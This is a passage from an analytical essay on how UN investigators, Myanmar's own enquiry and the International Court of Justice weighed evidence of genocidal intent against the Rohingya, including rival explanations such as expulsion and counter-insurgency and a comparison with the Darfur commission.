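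Another 2019 finding is more informative. By then, the Tatmadaw was fighting the Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine armed group, in the same state. The mission told the UN Human Rights Council that soldiers had again attacked civilians, but that it had found no evidence of mass sexual violence against Rakhine women. It inferred that senior commanders could control whether their troops used rape. This comparison helps rule out the idea that the army's soldiers commit mass rape wherever they fight. It is weaker because by 2019 the army knew that international investigators were watching. And although it shows that commanders had a choice in 2017, it does not show why they chose as they did.

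The mission also changed whose intent it was discussing. In 2018 it had assembled evidence to help a court judge particular perpetrators. In 2019 it turned to Myanmar's responsibility as a state, which it said an investigator could establish from a plan or a pattern of conduct, without naming the individuals responsible. It considered the Tatmadaw the most important state body involved, but not the only one. The mission no longer had to find one officer whose intent it could prove, but it still had to show that the pattern was aimed at destruction, which was no easier.

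The mission then claimed that the evidence of the state's genocidal intent, "identified in its last report, has strengthened". This slightly misdescribes the 2018 report, which had concentrated on individuals. The mission had some new evidence about the operations. In its final report to the UN Human Rights Council, it said that ethnic Rakhine, Mro and Khumi witnesses had confirmed how targeted and violent the attacks were. Their accounts also supported its view that the army controlled the civilians who took part. This evidence answered part of the objection that the mission's witnesses came from one side, and it made the facts more certain, but it added much less about the army's aim.

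The mission claimed to find genocidal intent in meetings before August 2017, where officials had threatened Rohingya village representatives with violence unless they accepted National Verification Cards. It reasoned that the threats were against the Rohingya as a people because officials addressed the villagers as representatives. Villagers at such meetings were told to "take the card or leave the country", and in Chut Pyin soldiers told them to accept it or die. The mission's argument about who the target was is sensible, but a threat that people can avoid by accepting a card is better evidence of coercion than of a settled intent to destroy them. The later massacre in Chut Pyin makes the death threat there more serious, though it does not prove that officials had already decided on the killing.

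One step in the mission's reasoning is also circular. Its grounds for finding a "strong inference of genocidal intent on the part of the State" included the state's "prior commission of genocide" (para. 90). Genocide requires genocidal intent, so the mission could not use the prior genocide to prove what Myanmar had intended in 2017. It could use it as a reason to suspect the same intent in 2019, but only if it had already established the intent in 2017 by other means.

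The mission's warning of a serious risk of further genocidal acts is easier to defend, because a warning does not require proof that anyone has already decided to act. About 600,000 Rohingya were still in Rakhine State under severe restrictions, hate speech continued, and the two highest-ranking officers on the mission's list were still in command. The mission had documented no violations in the previous year as grave as those of 2017, but that was little reassurance while the same army remained in control.

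### Whether later conduct can show intent in 2017

What people do after a crime can be evidence of what they wanted at the time. If a man burns down his neighbour's house and builds a garage on the land the following week, that is some evidence that he wanted the land. The evidence is weaker if he might have thought of the garage only after the fire. So in the Rohingya case, it would matter whether officials had planned before August 2017 to give Rohingya land to others, or decided to do so once it was empty.

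By April 2019 an estimated 40,600 structures had been destroyed, and more than 200 settlements had almost completely disappeared. The mission also found that bulldozing was continuing and that the government had reserved almost all the planned new housing for people who were not Rohingya. These findings make a temporary security operation a less plausible explanation. An army that expected the villagers to return would have had little reason to demolish undamaged homes, although it might have wanted to destroy evidence.

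An army that only wanted to expel people would also want to stop them from returning. To connect preventing return with destruction, the mission quoted the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2005 trial judgment against Vidoje Blagojević, a Bosnian Serb officer. The judges said that a forcible transfer could physically or biologically destroy a group if the group could never reconstitute itself. But in 2007 the appeals judges overturned his conviction for complicity in genocide, because his knowledge of the forced removal was not enough without knowledge of the mass killings. The bulldozing is therefore strong evidence that the removal was meant to be permanent, but weak evidence of an intent to destroy the group unless combined with the killings.

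The failure to punish soldiers is evidence mainly about their commanders. Seven soldiers received ten-year sentences for killing ten Rohingya at Inn Din, but Min Aung Hlaing pardoned them and they served less than a year. The two Reuters journalists who had exposed the killings spent longer in prison. The army did remove the general who led its western command, but Min Aung Hlaing reportedly blamed him for responding too slowly to warnings of attack, not for abuses against civilians. Commanders who had opposed the massacres would probably have acted differently. But the Tatmadaw also protected soldiers who committed crimes against other minorities, so impunity is clearer evidence that commanders tolerated the violence than that they intended genocide.

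Some of the army's later conduct weighs against a finding of genocidal intent. After 2017 the army still had hundreds of thousands of Rohingya in its power, and it did not repeat the massacres. The Court had treated similar restraint in the Croatian case as evidence against an intent to destroy. The mission could reply that Myanmar was now under international scrutiny, and that an army can intend to destroy part of a group without trying to kill everyone it controls. Both replies are reasonable, but if the mission uses the later bulldozing and pardons as evidence of what the army intended in 2017, it also has to consider the survival of the Rohingya who stayed.

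## Rival explanations of the same conduct

The survival of so many Rohingya matters because an army with a different purpose might have behaved similarly. An inference of genocidal intent is only as strong as the reasons for ruling out other explanations. The Tatmadaw may have been fighting an insurgency, driving the Rohingya out of the country or punishing them for ARSA's attacks, or some of its units may have been out of control. Each explanation implies something different about who would have been killed, where, and what would have happened afterwards.

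### Counter-insurgency

Myanmar's official explanation was that its forces were fighting ARSA. Aung San Suu Kyi, then foreign minister and de facto civilian leader, represented Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in December 2019. According to the Court's *Verbatim Record* (2019), she told the judges that several thousand ARSA fighters, many of them recruits from local villages, had attacked on 25 August 2017, apparently to seize Maungdaw Township. She said that soldiers had used the term "clearance operation" since the 1950s and that it simply meant clearing an area of insurgents.

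We would expect an army trying to defeat insurgents to attack hardest where they are, kill or detain mainly men of fighting age, and stop once the threat has passed. Some facts fit this explanation. The operations began within hours of ARSA's attack, soldiers singled out men and boys in some villages, and fighters who live among civilians are hard to identify. The Four Cuts doctrine also gives soldiers a military reason to burn villages whose residents have not attacked anyone.

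The extent of the destruction does not fit well with a campaign against an armed group. Aung San Suu Kyi counted armed incidents in more than 60 places and major clashes in 12, but the destruction reached at least 392 villages. She suggested that civilians might have looted or destroyed property after the fighting, but that does not account for the soldiers whom witnesses saw burning houses. Such a campaign also does not explain the killing of small children, which does nothing to defeat an armed group.

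### Expulsion

An army that wants to expel a population must use enough violence to make people flee, leave them a way out, and stop them from returning. It has little reason to kill people who are already leaving. Most of what happened after the attacks fits an aim of expulsion, including the bulldozed villages and the mines near the border. Survivors also remembered attackers telling them "go away" and "you don't belong here". About 725,000 people reached Bangladesh, compared with an estimated 10,000 dead, and soldiers who controlled the roads could have killed far more people.

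The explanation accounts less well for the massacre on the riverbank at Min Gyi and the killings on the way to the border. Its defenders can reply that a massacre in one village may frighten people in the next ten into leaving. That might explain why soldiers shot the men in the open, but it explains less well why they locked women inside houses and set the houses on fire, which left few witnesses to spread the fear.

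### Collective punishment

If the army wanted revenge for ARSA's attacks, we would expect it to have concentrated on villages it suspected of helping ARSA, and the attackers to have talked about ARSA during the violence. Afterwards it would probably have kept the survivors where they were, under tighter control, because punishment can't make people obey the army once they have left.

Revenge may well explain why individual soldiers were so brutal, but it does not explain the whole campaign. It fits the timing, since large operations followed ARSA's attacks in both 2016 and 2017. It also fits the cruelty, and the mission itself thought that soldiers used rape partly to punish. But the insults the mission quoted are about whether the Rohingya belonged in Myanmar, and hardly mention ARSA. Demolishing the villages and planning to settle other people there also make little sense as punishment.

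### Undisciplined units

The Tatmadaw's court of enquiry concluded that low-ranking soldiers might have committed some abuses by ignoring rules and orders, according to Frontier Myanmar's *A Tatmadaw taboo breaks*. If indiscipline explained the violence, some units should have behaved much worse than others, and officers should have intervened or punished the offenders once they found out. But witnesses described similar attacks across three townships, and the few soldiers who went to prison for the Inn Din killings soon received a pardon.

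A combination of two explanations is harder to dismiss. Commanders may have ordered an expulsion, which some units then turned into massacres. This would produce burning almost everywhere and mass killing in fewer places, and the best-documented massacres took place in a small number of the 392 damaged villages. The evidence against this explanation is that soldiers followed much the same sequence of actions at Min Gyi and Maung Nu, and committed gang rape in at least ten village tracts. Commanders who wanted only an expulsion would also have had reason to discipline the units that carried out massacres, even if just to protect themselves.

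The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each fact would be under each explanation.

| Fact | Counter-insurgency | Expulsion | Punishment | Undisciplined units | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages burned far from ARSA's attacks | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Similar methods in three townships | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Killing of people trapped or in flight | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Likely |
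| Killing of small children | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Survival of most who fled | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Demolition of what remained | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

No single purpose, including destruction, fits every row. Destruction explains the killings better than expulsion does, but expulsion better explains the number of survivors. All six rows are consistent with an army that wanted to kill many Rohingya and drive out the rest, but also with an expulsion in which some units committed massacres. To choose between these two explanations, an investigator has to know what the commanders ordered or accepted.

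### What the mission wrote about the rivals

The mission discussed other explanations in about 540 words of its 444-page detailed findings of 2018 (paras. 1434–1438). The explanations it considered there were a security operation, demographic change and displacement. It had rejected spontaneous violence a few paragraphs earlier, arguing that the operations were the work of "the army as a whole" and not of an isolated group of soldiers. It did not discuss collective punishment as a separate purpose.

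The mission first strengthened the official explanation, counter-insurgency, by adding that new villages near security posts and a controlled return of the refugees would have let the authorities screen out militants. It then objected that the operations made sense only if every Rohingya was a terrorist. Because the Tatmadaw knew the area and knew that ARSA was a limited threat, much smaller operations would have been enough. Min Aung Hlaing had also linked the operations to a "Bengali problem" that he dated to 1942, long before ARSA existed.

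These are good reasons to think that the army wanted more than to defeat ARSA. But the mission also argued that choosing a response known to be unlawful and disproportionate "reveals an alternative intent". That does not follow, because armies often fight insurgents by unlawful means and still want to defeat them. Even if the army had another intent, it could have been to expel the Rohingya.

The mission's argument about demographic change is odd, because deporting 725,000 people is an effective way to change a region's population. The mission reasoned that the authorities had pursued demographic change for years without such violence, and so did not need to kill more than 10,000 people or carry out the deportations. But the authorities may have decided that the slower methods were not working.

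The mission gave only three sentences to expulsion, the most serious of the three alternatives. It wrote that the argument "falls at the same hurdle", and cited the scale and brutality of the violence, the demolition of homes and the decades of oppression. But an army trying to expel a group would demolish homes too. The best evidence against expulsion was the killing of people who were trapped or already fleeing, which the mission had described at length elsewhere in the document but did not mention here. It had also conceded, in its discussion of population policy, that people can force a group out of an area without genocidal intent. The mission therefore asserted more than it argued when it rejected expulsion.

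### Myanmar's lawyers in December 2019

William Schabas, a law professor who has written a leading textbook on genocide, made the legal argument for Myanmar. He assumed for the sake of argument that soldiers had committed at least one of the acts in the Genocide Convention, and concentrated on intent. He argued that the Court should ask "is there another explanation?" rather than whether genocidal intent was plausible. If there was a reasonable one, he said, The Gambia had no chance of winning. He compared this to premeditated murder, where a court will not convict on circumstantial evidence if the killer's state of mind has another explanation.

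Schabas explained the conduct as deportation, an explanation he took from the ICC prosecutor. In April 2018 she had asked the court's judges whether she could investigate the removal of the Rohingya to Bangladesh, describing the clearance operation as "aimed at deporting all remaining Rohingya across the border". The judges authorised an investigation in November 2019. Schabas argued that if such an authoritative body saw deportation, "the genocide hypothesis necessarily fails".

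This was Myanmar's best point, but it proves less than Schabas claimed. Bangladesh belongs to the ICC but Myanmar does not, so the prosecutor needed a crime that had taken place partly in Bangladesh, and deportation across the border was the obvious one. Her choice therefore shows little about whether she thought the army also wanted to destroy the Rohingya. Schabas also said that her request relied heavily on the mission's reports. That cannot be quite right, because the mission had given only oral updates by April 2018.

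He was also wrong to tell the judges that the mission had failed "entirely to address the issue of alternative explanations", because it had devoted a whole passage to them. A stronger criticism would have been that it had written little about deportation. According to the transcript published by Eleven Myanmar, he complained the next day that The Gambia's case rested entirely on the mission's reports, so a flaw in the mission's reasoning on this point would have mattered a great deal.

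Aung San Suu Kyi conceded that soldiers might have used disproportionate force or failed to distinguish fighters from civilians, but asked whether a state that prosecutes its own soldiers could have genocidal intent. Her examples of such prosecutions were weak. She admitted that the soldiers convicted over the killings at Inn Din had received a pardon, and said that many people in Myanmar were unhappy about it. The army had announced another court martial over killings at Gutar Pyin only two weeks after The Gambia filed its case.

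At the hearing on emergency measures, Schabas argued that the Court should order them only if genocidal intent was plausibly the only reasonable inference. Völkerrechtsblog's *All eyes on the Court* points out that the Court does not have to find a breach of the Convention at that stage. The Court ordered the measures in January 2020.

### Myanmar's own Commission of Enquiry

Three days before that order, Myanmar's Independent Commission of Enquiry delivered its report to the President. He had appointed its four members on 30 July 2018, two from Myanmar and two from abroad, according to Asia News Network (2020). The foreign members were the chair, Rosario Manalo, a former deputy foreign minister of the Philippines, and a former UN Under-Secretary-General from Japan.

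Unlike the mission, the Commission of Enquiry could work in Rakhine State. By November 2019 it had about 1,500 witness statements and had interviewed 29 soldiers who took part in the operations and 20 police officers from the posts that ARSA attacked, testimony the mission did not have. But Aung San Suu Kyi described the witnesses as coming from groups in Rakhine, and most Rohingya survivors were by then in Bangladesh. The soldiers interviewed had served in Rakhine between 25 August and 5 September 2017, although villages continued to burn after that.

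The Commission of Enquiry found that members of the security forces had committed war crimes and other grave abuses, and had killed innocent villagers and destroyed homes (Frontier Myanmar's *War crimes not genocide committed against Rohingya*). It also wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to argue, much less conclude" that the perpetrators had genocidal intent (The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar-appointed panel finds war crimes but no genocide against Rohingya* (2020)). A careful investigator could find the evidence insufficient to conclude that there was genocidal intent, but the massacres and the Commander-in-Chief's own words make it much harder to defend the claim that the evidence was insufficient even to argue for it.

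The public received a 15-page summary. According to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar president says military courts must investigate* (2020), the summary gave an official death toll of 376 ARSA fighters, 13 soldiers and police, two government employees and 13 civilians. The first two figures match those in the army's 2017 investigation. The summary also mentioned mass killings in three villages, which is hard to reconcile with 13 dead civilians unless the official count treated villagers as fighters. Its figure of more than 40,000 destroyed homes, however, is close to what satellite images show.

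Critics attacked the Commission of Enquiry's independence. Global Justice Center's *Myanmar’s Independent Commission of Enquiry* notes that the commission was the eighth such body Myanmar had set up since 2012 and that it delivered its report almost six months late. The Burmese Rohingya Organisation UK's *Myanmar Investigation Tries to “Sweep the Rohingya Genocide Under the Carpet”* (2020) called the investigation an attempt to whitewash the army's violence, and Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar government Rohingya report falls short* (2020) criticised its "selective admissions". The President agreed with the findings and passed the report to the army chief, whom the UN mission wanted prosecutors to investigate.

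These are good reasons to distrust the finding on intent. They also make the admissions more credible, because a government-appointed body had no obvious reason to invent war crimes by government soldiers. After January 2020 it was much harder for Myanmar to argue that the operations had been lawful, so its defence depended more on showing that soldiers had gone too far or that the aim was expulsion.

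### The UN Commission of Inquiry on Darfur

In 2005 another UN body, the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur (the Darfur Commission), also examined a campaign of killing, rape, burning and displacement, but concluded that Sudan's government "has not pursued a policy of genocide" (United Nations, 2005). Government forces and allied militias known as the Janjaweed were attacking villages of the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa in western Sudan. Sudan admitted the commission's investigators, who could inspect graves and question officials as well as victims.

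The Darfur Commission accepted much of the case that genocide had occurred. It found systematic killing, serious harm and the deliberate destruction of villages and crops, and it treated the victims as a protected group because they and their attackers had come to see each other as different peoples. It also wrote that the scale of the atrocities and the attackers' racist remarks could indicate genocidal intent, but it thought other facts outweighed them.

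The Darfur Commission's main example was an attack in January 2004 on Wadi Saleh, a group of 25 villages with about 11,000 Fur inhabitants. The attackers gathered the people who had not escaped and executed 15 men whose names they read from a list, seven local leaders, and 205 young villagers whom they accused of being rebels. They sent the women, boys and elderly men to a nearby village, and about 800 people survived. The Commission inferred that the attackers wanted to kill suspected rebels and clear out everyone else, so that the rebels would have nowhere to hide.

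The Darfur Commission also noted that displaced people were living in camps where Sudan generally allowed aid organisations to provide food, water and medicine, and that attackers had left some ethnically mixed villages alone. In its last example, militiamen shot a man who resisted when they tried to take his only camel, but spared his brother, who let them take 200. The Commission argued that attackers who wanted to annihilate the group would have killed both. This example is much weaker and shows very little about policy, because robbers can choose whom they kill in one village while their government pursues genocide elsewhere.

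The UN commission on Darfur concluded that those who planned the attacks wanted to drive people from their homes, "primarily for purposes of counter-insurgency warfare", but it did not accept this as an excuse. UN News' *UN commission finds Sudanese Government responsible for crimes in Darfur* reports that the commission rebutted the government's claim that the attacks had a counter-insurgency purpose and found that the government might be responsible for persecution. The commission left open whether individual officials had genocidal intent, which a court would have to decide.

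*Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur* (2005), a February 2005 critique with the same title as the report it criticises, objects that this conclusion confuses motive with intent. The Darfur Commission had itself distinguished the two, and someone who destroys a group in order to defeat rebels still commits genocide. The objection is right that counter-insurgency is a motive, but it does not refute the finding that the planners intended expulsion, which is a rival intent whatever their motive was.

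### Why the two UN bodies disagreed

The most important factual difference is how the attackers treated people they had already captured. At Wadi Saleh they killed men they accused of being rebels and sent the women away. At Min Gyi soldiers went on to kill women and girls as well. Sudan was also fighting two substantial rebel movements, whereas most ARSA attackers had sticks and knives.

Attackers in Darfur spared some mixed villages, but attackers in Rakhine State burned the Rohingya settlements in such villages and left their neighbours' standing. That makes ethnic targeting clearer in Rakhine, although an army might do the same to expel a group. The survival of displaced people is also stronger evidence against genocidal intent in Darfur, because they remained in areas that Sudan controlled. Most surviving Rohingya had escaped to another country, beyond the Tatmadaw's reach.

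But the two bodies also reasoned differently about similar facts. The Darfur Commission took the fact that attackers executed selected men and local leaders as a sign that they did not want to destroy the group. The mission thought that singling out influential men was evidence of a plan of destruction. Either reading can be right, depending on whether the attackers chose the men as suspected rebels or because the community could not recover without them. The Darfur Commission also did not discuss how closely Wadi Saleh resembled Srebrenica, where the Yugoslavia tribunal had found genocide even though the army sent the women and children away.

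The Darfur Commission asked whether the government had a genocidal policy, and quoted the tribunal's statement that a conviction requires intent to be "unequivocally established". The mission asked whether there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the factors allowing an inference of genocidal intent were present. The Darfur Commission would probably have answered yes to that question, since it had already identified several of those factors. The ICC later charged Sudan's president with genocide under a similarly low standard of proof.

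It is less clear what the mission would have found if it had asked the Darfur Commission's question. The killings at Min Gyi would have been strong evidence of a genocidal policy. But the mission would also have had to weigh the hundreds of thousands who escaped, and the 600,000 who stayed, as evidence against one. It did not do this in its five paragraphs on other explanations.

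## How the International Court of Justice judged the evidence in 2026

The Court had to examine the other explanations at greater length than the mission had, because it could hold Myanmar responsible for genocide only if it found that none of them was a reasonable reading of the evidence. On 19 November 2026, nine of its 15 judges found that none was. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, gives the votes on the main findings.

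| Finding | Votes |
|---|---|
| Myanmar committed genocide | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined its forces' attacks | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to punish those responsible | 11 to 4 |
| It failed to pass the laws that the Genocide Convention requires | 14 to 1 |
| It did not directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide | 14 to 1 |

The majority on genocide included two South Africans, Dire Tladi and Navi Pillay, according to Mail & Guardian. The Gambia had appointed Pillay for this case, as a state may do when it has no judge of its own nationality on the bench. In 1998 she was one of the three Rwanda tribunal judges who convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu of genocide.

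The Gambia accused Myanmar of the same four acts that the mission had found. Aceris Law reports that the Court considered three of them proved: killing (Article II(a) of the Convention), serious bodily or mental harm (II(b)), and measures intended to prevent births (II(d)). The Court did not find that Myanmar had imposed living conditions calculated to destroy the group (II(c)). In 2019 the mission had instead doubted the prevention of births, which it called only "possibly" established.

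dpa-AFX's *Top UN Court Finds Myanmar Guilty Of Genocide Against Rohingya* reports that the Court's President, Yuji Iwasawa, said the murder of infants "supports the inference" that the security forces meant to prevent births. Killing a baby does not prevent a birth, so this evidence can only help to show what soldiers were trying to achieve by other means, such as rape.

The Court counted the army's hate speech as evidence of intent but rejected the claim of incitement. These findings are compatible because a general's insults can be evidence of what he wants to happen to a group even if he doesn't directly tell civilians to carry it out.

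### The standard of proof

The Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. As Milanovic explains in EJIL: Talk!, Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to reconsider this standard, but they kept it. He thinks the standard is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the Court avoided that phrase in its earlier genocide cases only because it belongs to criminal trials.

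Myanmar had made the same argument. In a pleading on moigovnews (2026), its lawyers described the standard as "effectively the same" as the criminal one and said The Gambia accepted in principle that it had to meet a higher burden than usual. So the parties disagreed much more about whether the evidence met the standard than about what the standard was.

### The mission's facts and the mission's conclusions

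The Court treated the mission's factual reports as generally reliable. It saw the mission's lower standard of "reasonable grounds" as a reason for some caution, but considered the mission's methods rigorous and its findings well corroborated. According to Milanovic, the Court rated the mission above similar sources it had relied on in earlier cases.

Aceris Law writes that third-party legal conclusions had "no probative value" for the Court, which drew its own. The judges could use the mission's factual finding that soldiers trapped people on the riverbank at Min Gyi and killed the men. But they gave no weight to its legal view that the factors allowing an inference of genocidal intent were present, the conclusion that made its report famous.

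The Court was right to use the report this way. The mission had inferred genocidal intent from the killings, the rapes and the rest of its evidence. A judge who has already weighed those facts learns nothing new about the army from the mission's opinion of them. If that opinion makes her more confident of genocidal intent, she is counting the same evidence twice. The mission had also asked an easier question than the one the Court had to answer.

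However, the line between fact and legal conclusion is not always clear. The mission wrote that soldiers "targeted" children. This could mean that soldiers shot children, which a witness can see, or that they singled children out because they were children, which is an inference about purpose. If a court accepts the second meaning as a finding of fact, it accepts part of the legal conclusion it is supposed to reach for itself.

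Findings made on reasonable grounds could help support a fully conclusive case because the Court did not rely on them alone. It compared the mission's reports with witness evidence, satellite images and other documents. Akin compares this with an earlier judgment about Uganda's war in the Congo, in which the Court was cautious about evidence prepared for litigation and claims from a single source. It preferred accounts recorded at the time by people with direct knowledge, and gave particular weight to what a party admitted against its own interest. By that rule, the war crimes that Myanmar's own Commission of Enquiry acknowledged should count for more than its finding that there was no genocide.

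The Court also concentrated on fewer places than the mission, which had verified operations in 54. It examined Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu in detail and seven other locations more briefly, and then turned to what the operations had in common (paras. 186–282). IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) reports that the January hearings had covered the same three villages. A court can draw conclusions about a campaign without being certain about every attack, if it is sure what happened in a few villages and has good evidence that the others suffered in the same way.

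### What the Mechanism added

The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar gave both parties in this case 40 detailed witness statements, nine analytical reports, a sworn statement by its head, Nicholas Koumjian, and records of two meetings with military defectors. Milanovic notes that the Mechanism collected its evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind. The Mechanism says the Court gave considerable weight to the witness statements and six of the reports because of the Mechanism's demanding methodology.

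The records of the defectors were potentially the most valuable part, because the mission had been unable to interview any serving soldiers. Someone who had been in the army might know what officers told their troops before an attack. But there were only two records, and what they could show about the commanders' aims would depend on the defectors' rank and where they had served.

The nine reports covered several subjects that bear on intent, including the army's Western Regional Command, the destruction of Rohingya property, and the government's encouragement of Buddhists from Bangladesh to settle in Rakhine State. One report examined ARSA's weapons, and it could have helped Myanmar if it had shown that the group was a serious military threat.

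The evidence also included a report on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. The Court found that the military had organised a coordinated network of accounts there that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat. The network shows that the military as an institution had adopted this message, so the hatred is harder to dismiss as soldiers' private opinion than if the only evidence were a slur from one policeman. But we can't tell from the network whether the military wanted to drive the Rohingya out or to kill them.

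The Mechanism's evidence had weaknesses that the mission's critics would recognise. The Mechanism shared only material that witnesses had agreed to release and that it thought would put nobody at risk, sometimes with redactions. It describes this selection as small but representative, but the judges could not check whether it was representative. At the hearings they heard three witnesses and one expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, so Myanmar's lawyers never questioned most of the people whose statements the judges read.

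The Mechanism was also not a fully independent check on the mission. It held the mission's files and probably took many of its statements from the same refugee population. Its work is better evidence that witnesses stood by detailed accounts when an investigator prepared them for court than that other people had seen the same things.

### Evidence that only Myanmar had

Neither body could enter Myanmar or obtain the army's internal orders. Myanmar had kept investigators out, controlled much of the relevant information and had not properly investigated the operations itself. In those circumstances, according to Akin, the Court allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact".

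The phrase goes back to the Court's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines and had no document proving that Albania knew of them. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not in itself prove knowledge, and did not oblige Albania to prove its innocence. But because a state can seldom collect direct evidence on another state's territory, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

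The indirect evidence in that case was good. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts the Court sent to the coast reported that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying mines so near the shore. The judges never established who had laid the minefield, but they concluded that Albania must have known about it and should have warned the ships.

The principle is harder to apply to Myanmar. Albania's knowledge of a minefield was a fairly simple matter, and the geography of one stretch of coast did much to prove it. Nothing comparable in Rakhine State could show what commanders wanted. The army's control of the area is better evidence that its leaders knew about the massacres than that they had planned them in order to destroy the Rohingya.

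The principle also does not make a refusal proof of guilt. In *Corfu Channel* Britain itself withheld some naval orders as secret, and the Court declined to draw conclusions from this beyond what the ships' conduct showed. Refusing access is often weak evidence of guilt, because a government can also refuse out of pride, habit or fear of exposing some other crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Myanmar's government would have kept UN investigators out 95 per cent of the time if its army had committed genocide, and 80 per cent of the time if the army had committed lesser crimes or none. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.2.

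A court has better reason to draw conclusions from a state's failure to produce evidence when that evidence would support the state's own claim. Myanmar said that its troops had been fighting insurgents. The court found "no evidence before the Court" that they had distinguished between civilians and fighters, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling is 'not fair'* (2026). If officers had ordered their men in writing to spare civilians, or had filed reports on how they identified ARSA members, Myanmar could have produced those documents.

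The same reasoning would have been unfair if the Court had used it to fill gaps in The Gambia's case. The Court could not infer a genocidal purpose from Myanmar's failure to show an innocent one. Aceris Law explains that the Court used the wider inferences for matters largely or exclusively within Myanmar's knowledge, without reversing the burden of proof or requiring Myanmar to disprove genocide. That limit is clear in principle, but in practice a state that offers no documents will always find it harder to make its explanation look reasonable.

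The Court also found that Myanmar had broken the 2020 order to preserve evidence. Much of the bulldozing the mission described was over by then, so the breach covers only evidence that still existed in January 2020. Nobody can know what the missing material would have shown, and governments sometimes lose evidence through neglect. The breach is still a good reason to accept indirect evidence from the other side, because otherwise a state could improve its defence by letting its records and graves disappear.

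### The evidence of intent

The Court weighed nine factors together, which Akin lists as the long discrimination against the Rohingya, military-sponsored hate speech, earlier military operations, forcible displacement, the selection of Rohingya villages, the destruction and resettlement of Rohingya land, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the systematic nature and scale of the conduct.

The Court rejected the idea that judges must identify a rigid or uniform "pattern of conduct" before they can infer intent. Evidence of intent no longer has to come only from the killings and other prohibited acts. Taking away a group's citizenship or settling other people on its land can help explain why soldiers killed members of that group, even though neither is one of the five acts of genocide.

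Like much of the mission's evidence, most of the nine factors do little to distinguish an intent to destroy the Rohingya from an intent to expel them. Forcible displacement is an especially odd factor to include, because an army that only wanted to expel them would also try to displace them. Displacement can support a finding that the army attacked the Rohingya as a group, but it cannot by itself make an intent to destroy more likely than an intent to expel.

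The Court seems to have recognised this, because according to Regan it gave particular weight to the widespread sexual violence, the "extreme acts of violence against children" and the attacks on people trying to flee. It cited estimates that up to 2,109 children under five had died (WGCU). These facts are much harder to explain as steps in an expulsion. The mission had not used the attacks on fleeing people in its own argument against expulsion as the explanation.

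### Counter-insurgency, punishment and displacement

Counter-insurgency was the easiest of Myanmar's explanations to reject. The Court accepted that ARSA had attacked the security forces and that credible evidence linked it to violence against civilians. But Iwasawa said that executing men and boys, raping women, killing babies, methodically burning villages and attacking people as they fled were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations" (WGCU).

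Milanovic adds that the great majority of the victims were already in the army's power when it harmed them, so Myanmar could not plausibly claim that they had died in lawful attacks on an enemy. The Court also clarified that a killing can be an act of genocide even if the laws of war permit it. This made little practical difference here, because hardly any of the disputed killings could have been lawful.

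The court considered collective punishment separately, which the mission had not done. Iwasawa said that the violence "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population" (Regan). But excessive violence does not rule out revenge as the motive, because soldiers who want revenge do not stop once they have inflicted enough suffering to punish. A better reason to reject punishment as the whole explanation is the evidence that the army acted in the same way in many places and then prevented the survivors from coming home.

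The most important rival explanation to genocidal intent was that the army meant to displace the Rohingya. The Court rejected this explanation partly because of the contrast with the Balkan cases, where it had seen a plan to move people out. That contrast helps The Gambia most if it means that soldiers killed people they could have sent across the border. It helps less if it means only that the army didn't arrange transport, because more than 700,000 people left anyway and burning villages also drives out their inhabitants.

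### When an army has more than one aim

Myanmar assumed that each of its explanations excluded genocidal intent. The Court held that they did not necessarily do so, because an army can intend to destroy a population while also pursuing a military objective or expelling that population. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, summarizes the rule as requiring that genocidal intent be the only reasonable inference, "but not the only intent".

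Suppose a judge thinks it 90 per cent likely that an army wanted both to expel a group and to destroy it, 7 per cent likely that it wanted only to destroy it, and 3 per cent likely that it wanted only to expel it. She is then 93 per cent sure that the army wanted to expel the group and 97 per cent sure that it wanted to destroy it. Proving that expulsion was an aim does not help the defence, because on her estimates an army that wanted expulsion very probably had a genocidal aim as well.

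The defence needs evidence for the remaining 3 per cent, in which the army wanted to expel the group without destroying it. It might show that officers punished soldiers for killing civilians, or that troops regularly let captured families go. An accused state therefore has a harder case, since it can no longer win just by naming another purpose, as Schabas tried to do for Myanmar in 2019. But the applicant still has to show why expulsion alone is not a reasonable explanation. Pointing out that the two aims are compatible is not enough, because that shows only that the army could have had both.

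According to Klamberg, the judges agreed on this rule but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He thinks courts need a method for testing whether an alternative explanation has support in the evidence and whether it excludes genocidal intent. Both tests are sensible, and the second was largely missing from the mission's analysis. The mission tried to show that other explanations were unreasonable, when for some of them it only needed to show that they were compatible with an intent to destroy.

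### The six dissenters

The six judges in the minority wrote a joint opinion. China's judge, Xue Hanqin, was almost certainly one of them, since she voted in Myanmar's favour on all but one count (The Straits Times' *Myanmar says UN court ruling finding it responsible for Rohingya genocide ‘unfair’*).

They had no doubt that the army had committed serious human rights violations, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, but they considered forced displacement and collective punishment each a reasonable explanation of its conduct. As Akin summarises the opinion, they also thought that the majority had failed to exclude these explanations and had weakened the standard of proof by accumulating contextual material.

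The objection about context is right for several of the nine factors. If discriminatory laws are as likely to come before an expulsion as before a genocide, their likelihood ratio is 1, and five such factors combined also have a ratio of 1. A long list of them can still make a judge more certain than the evidence justifies.

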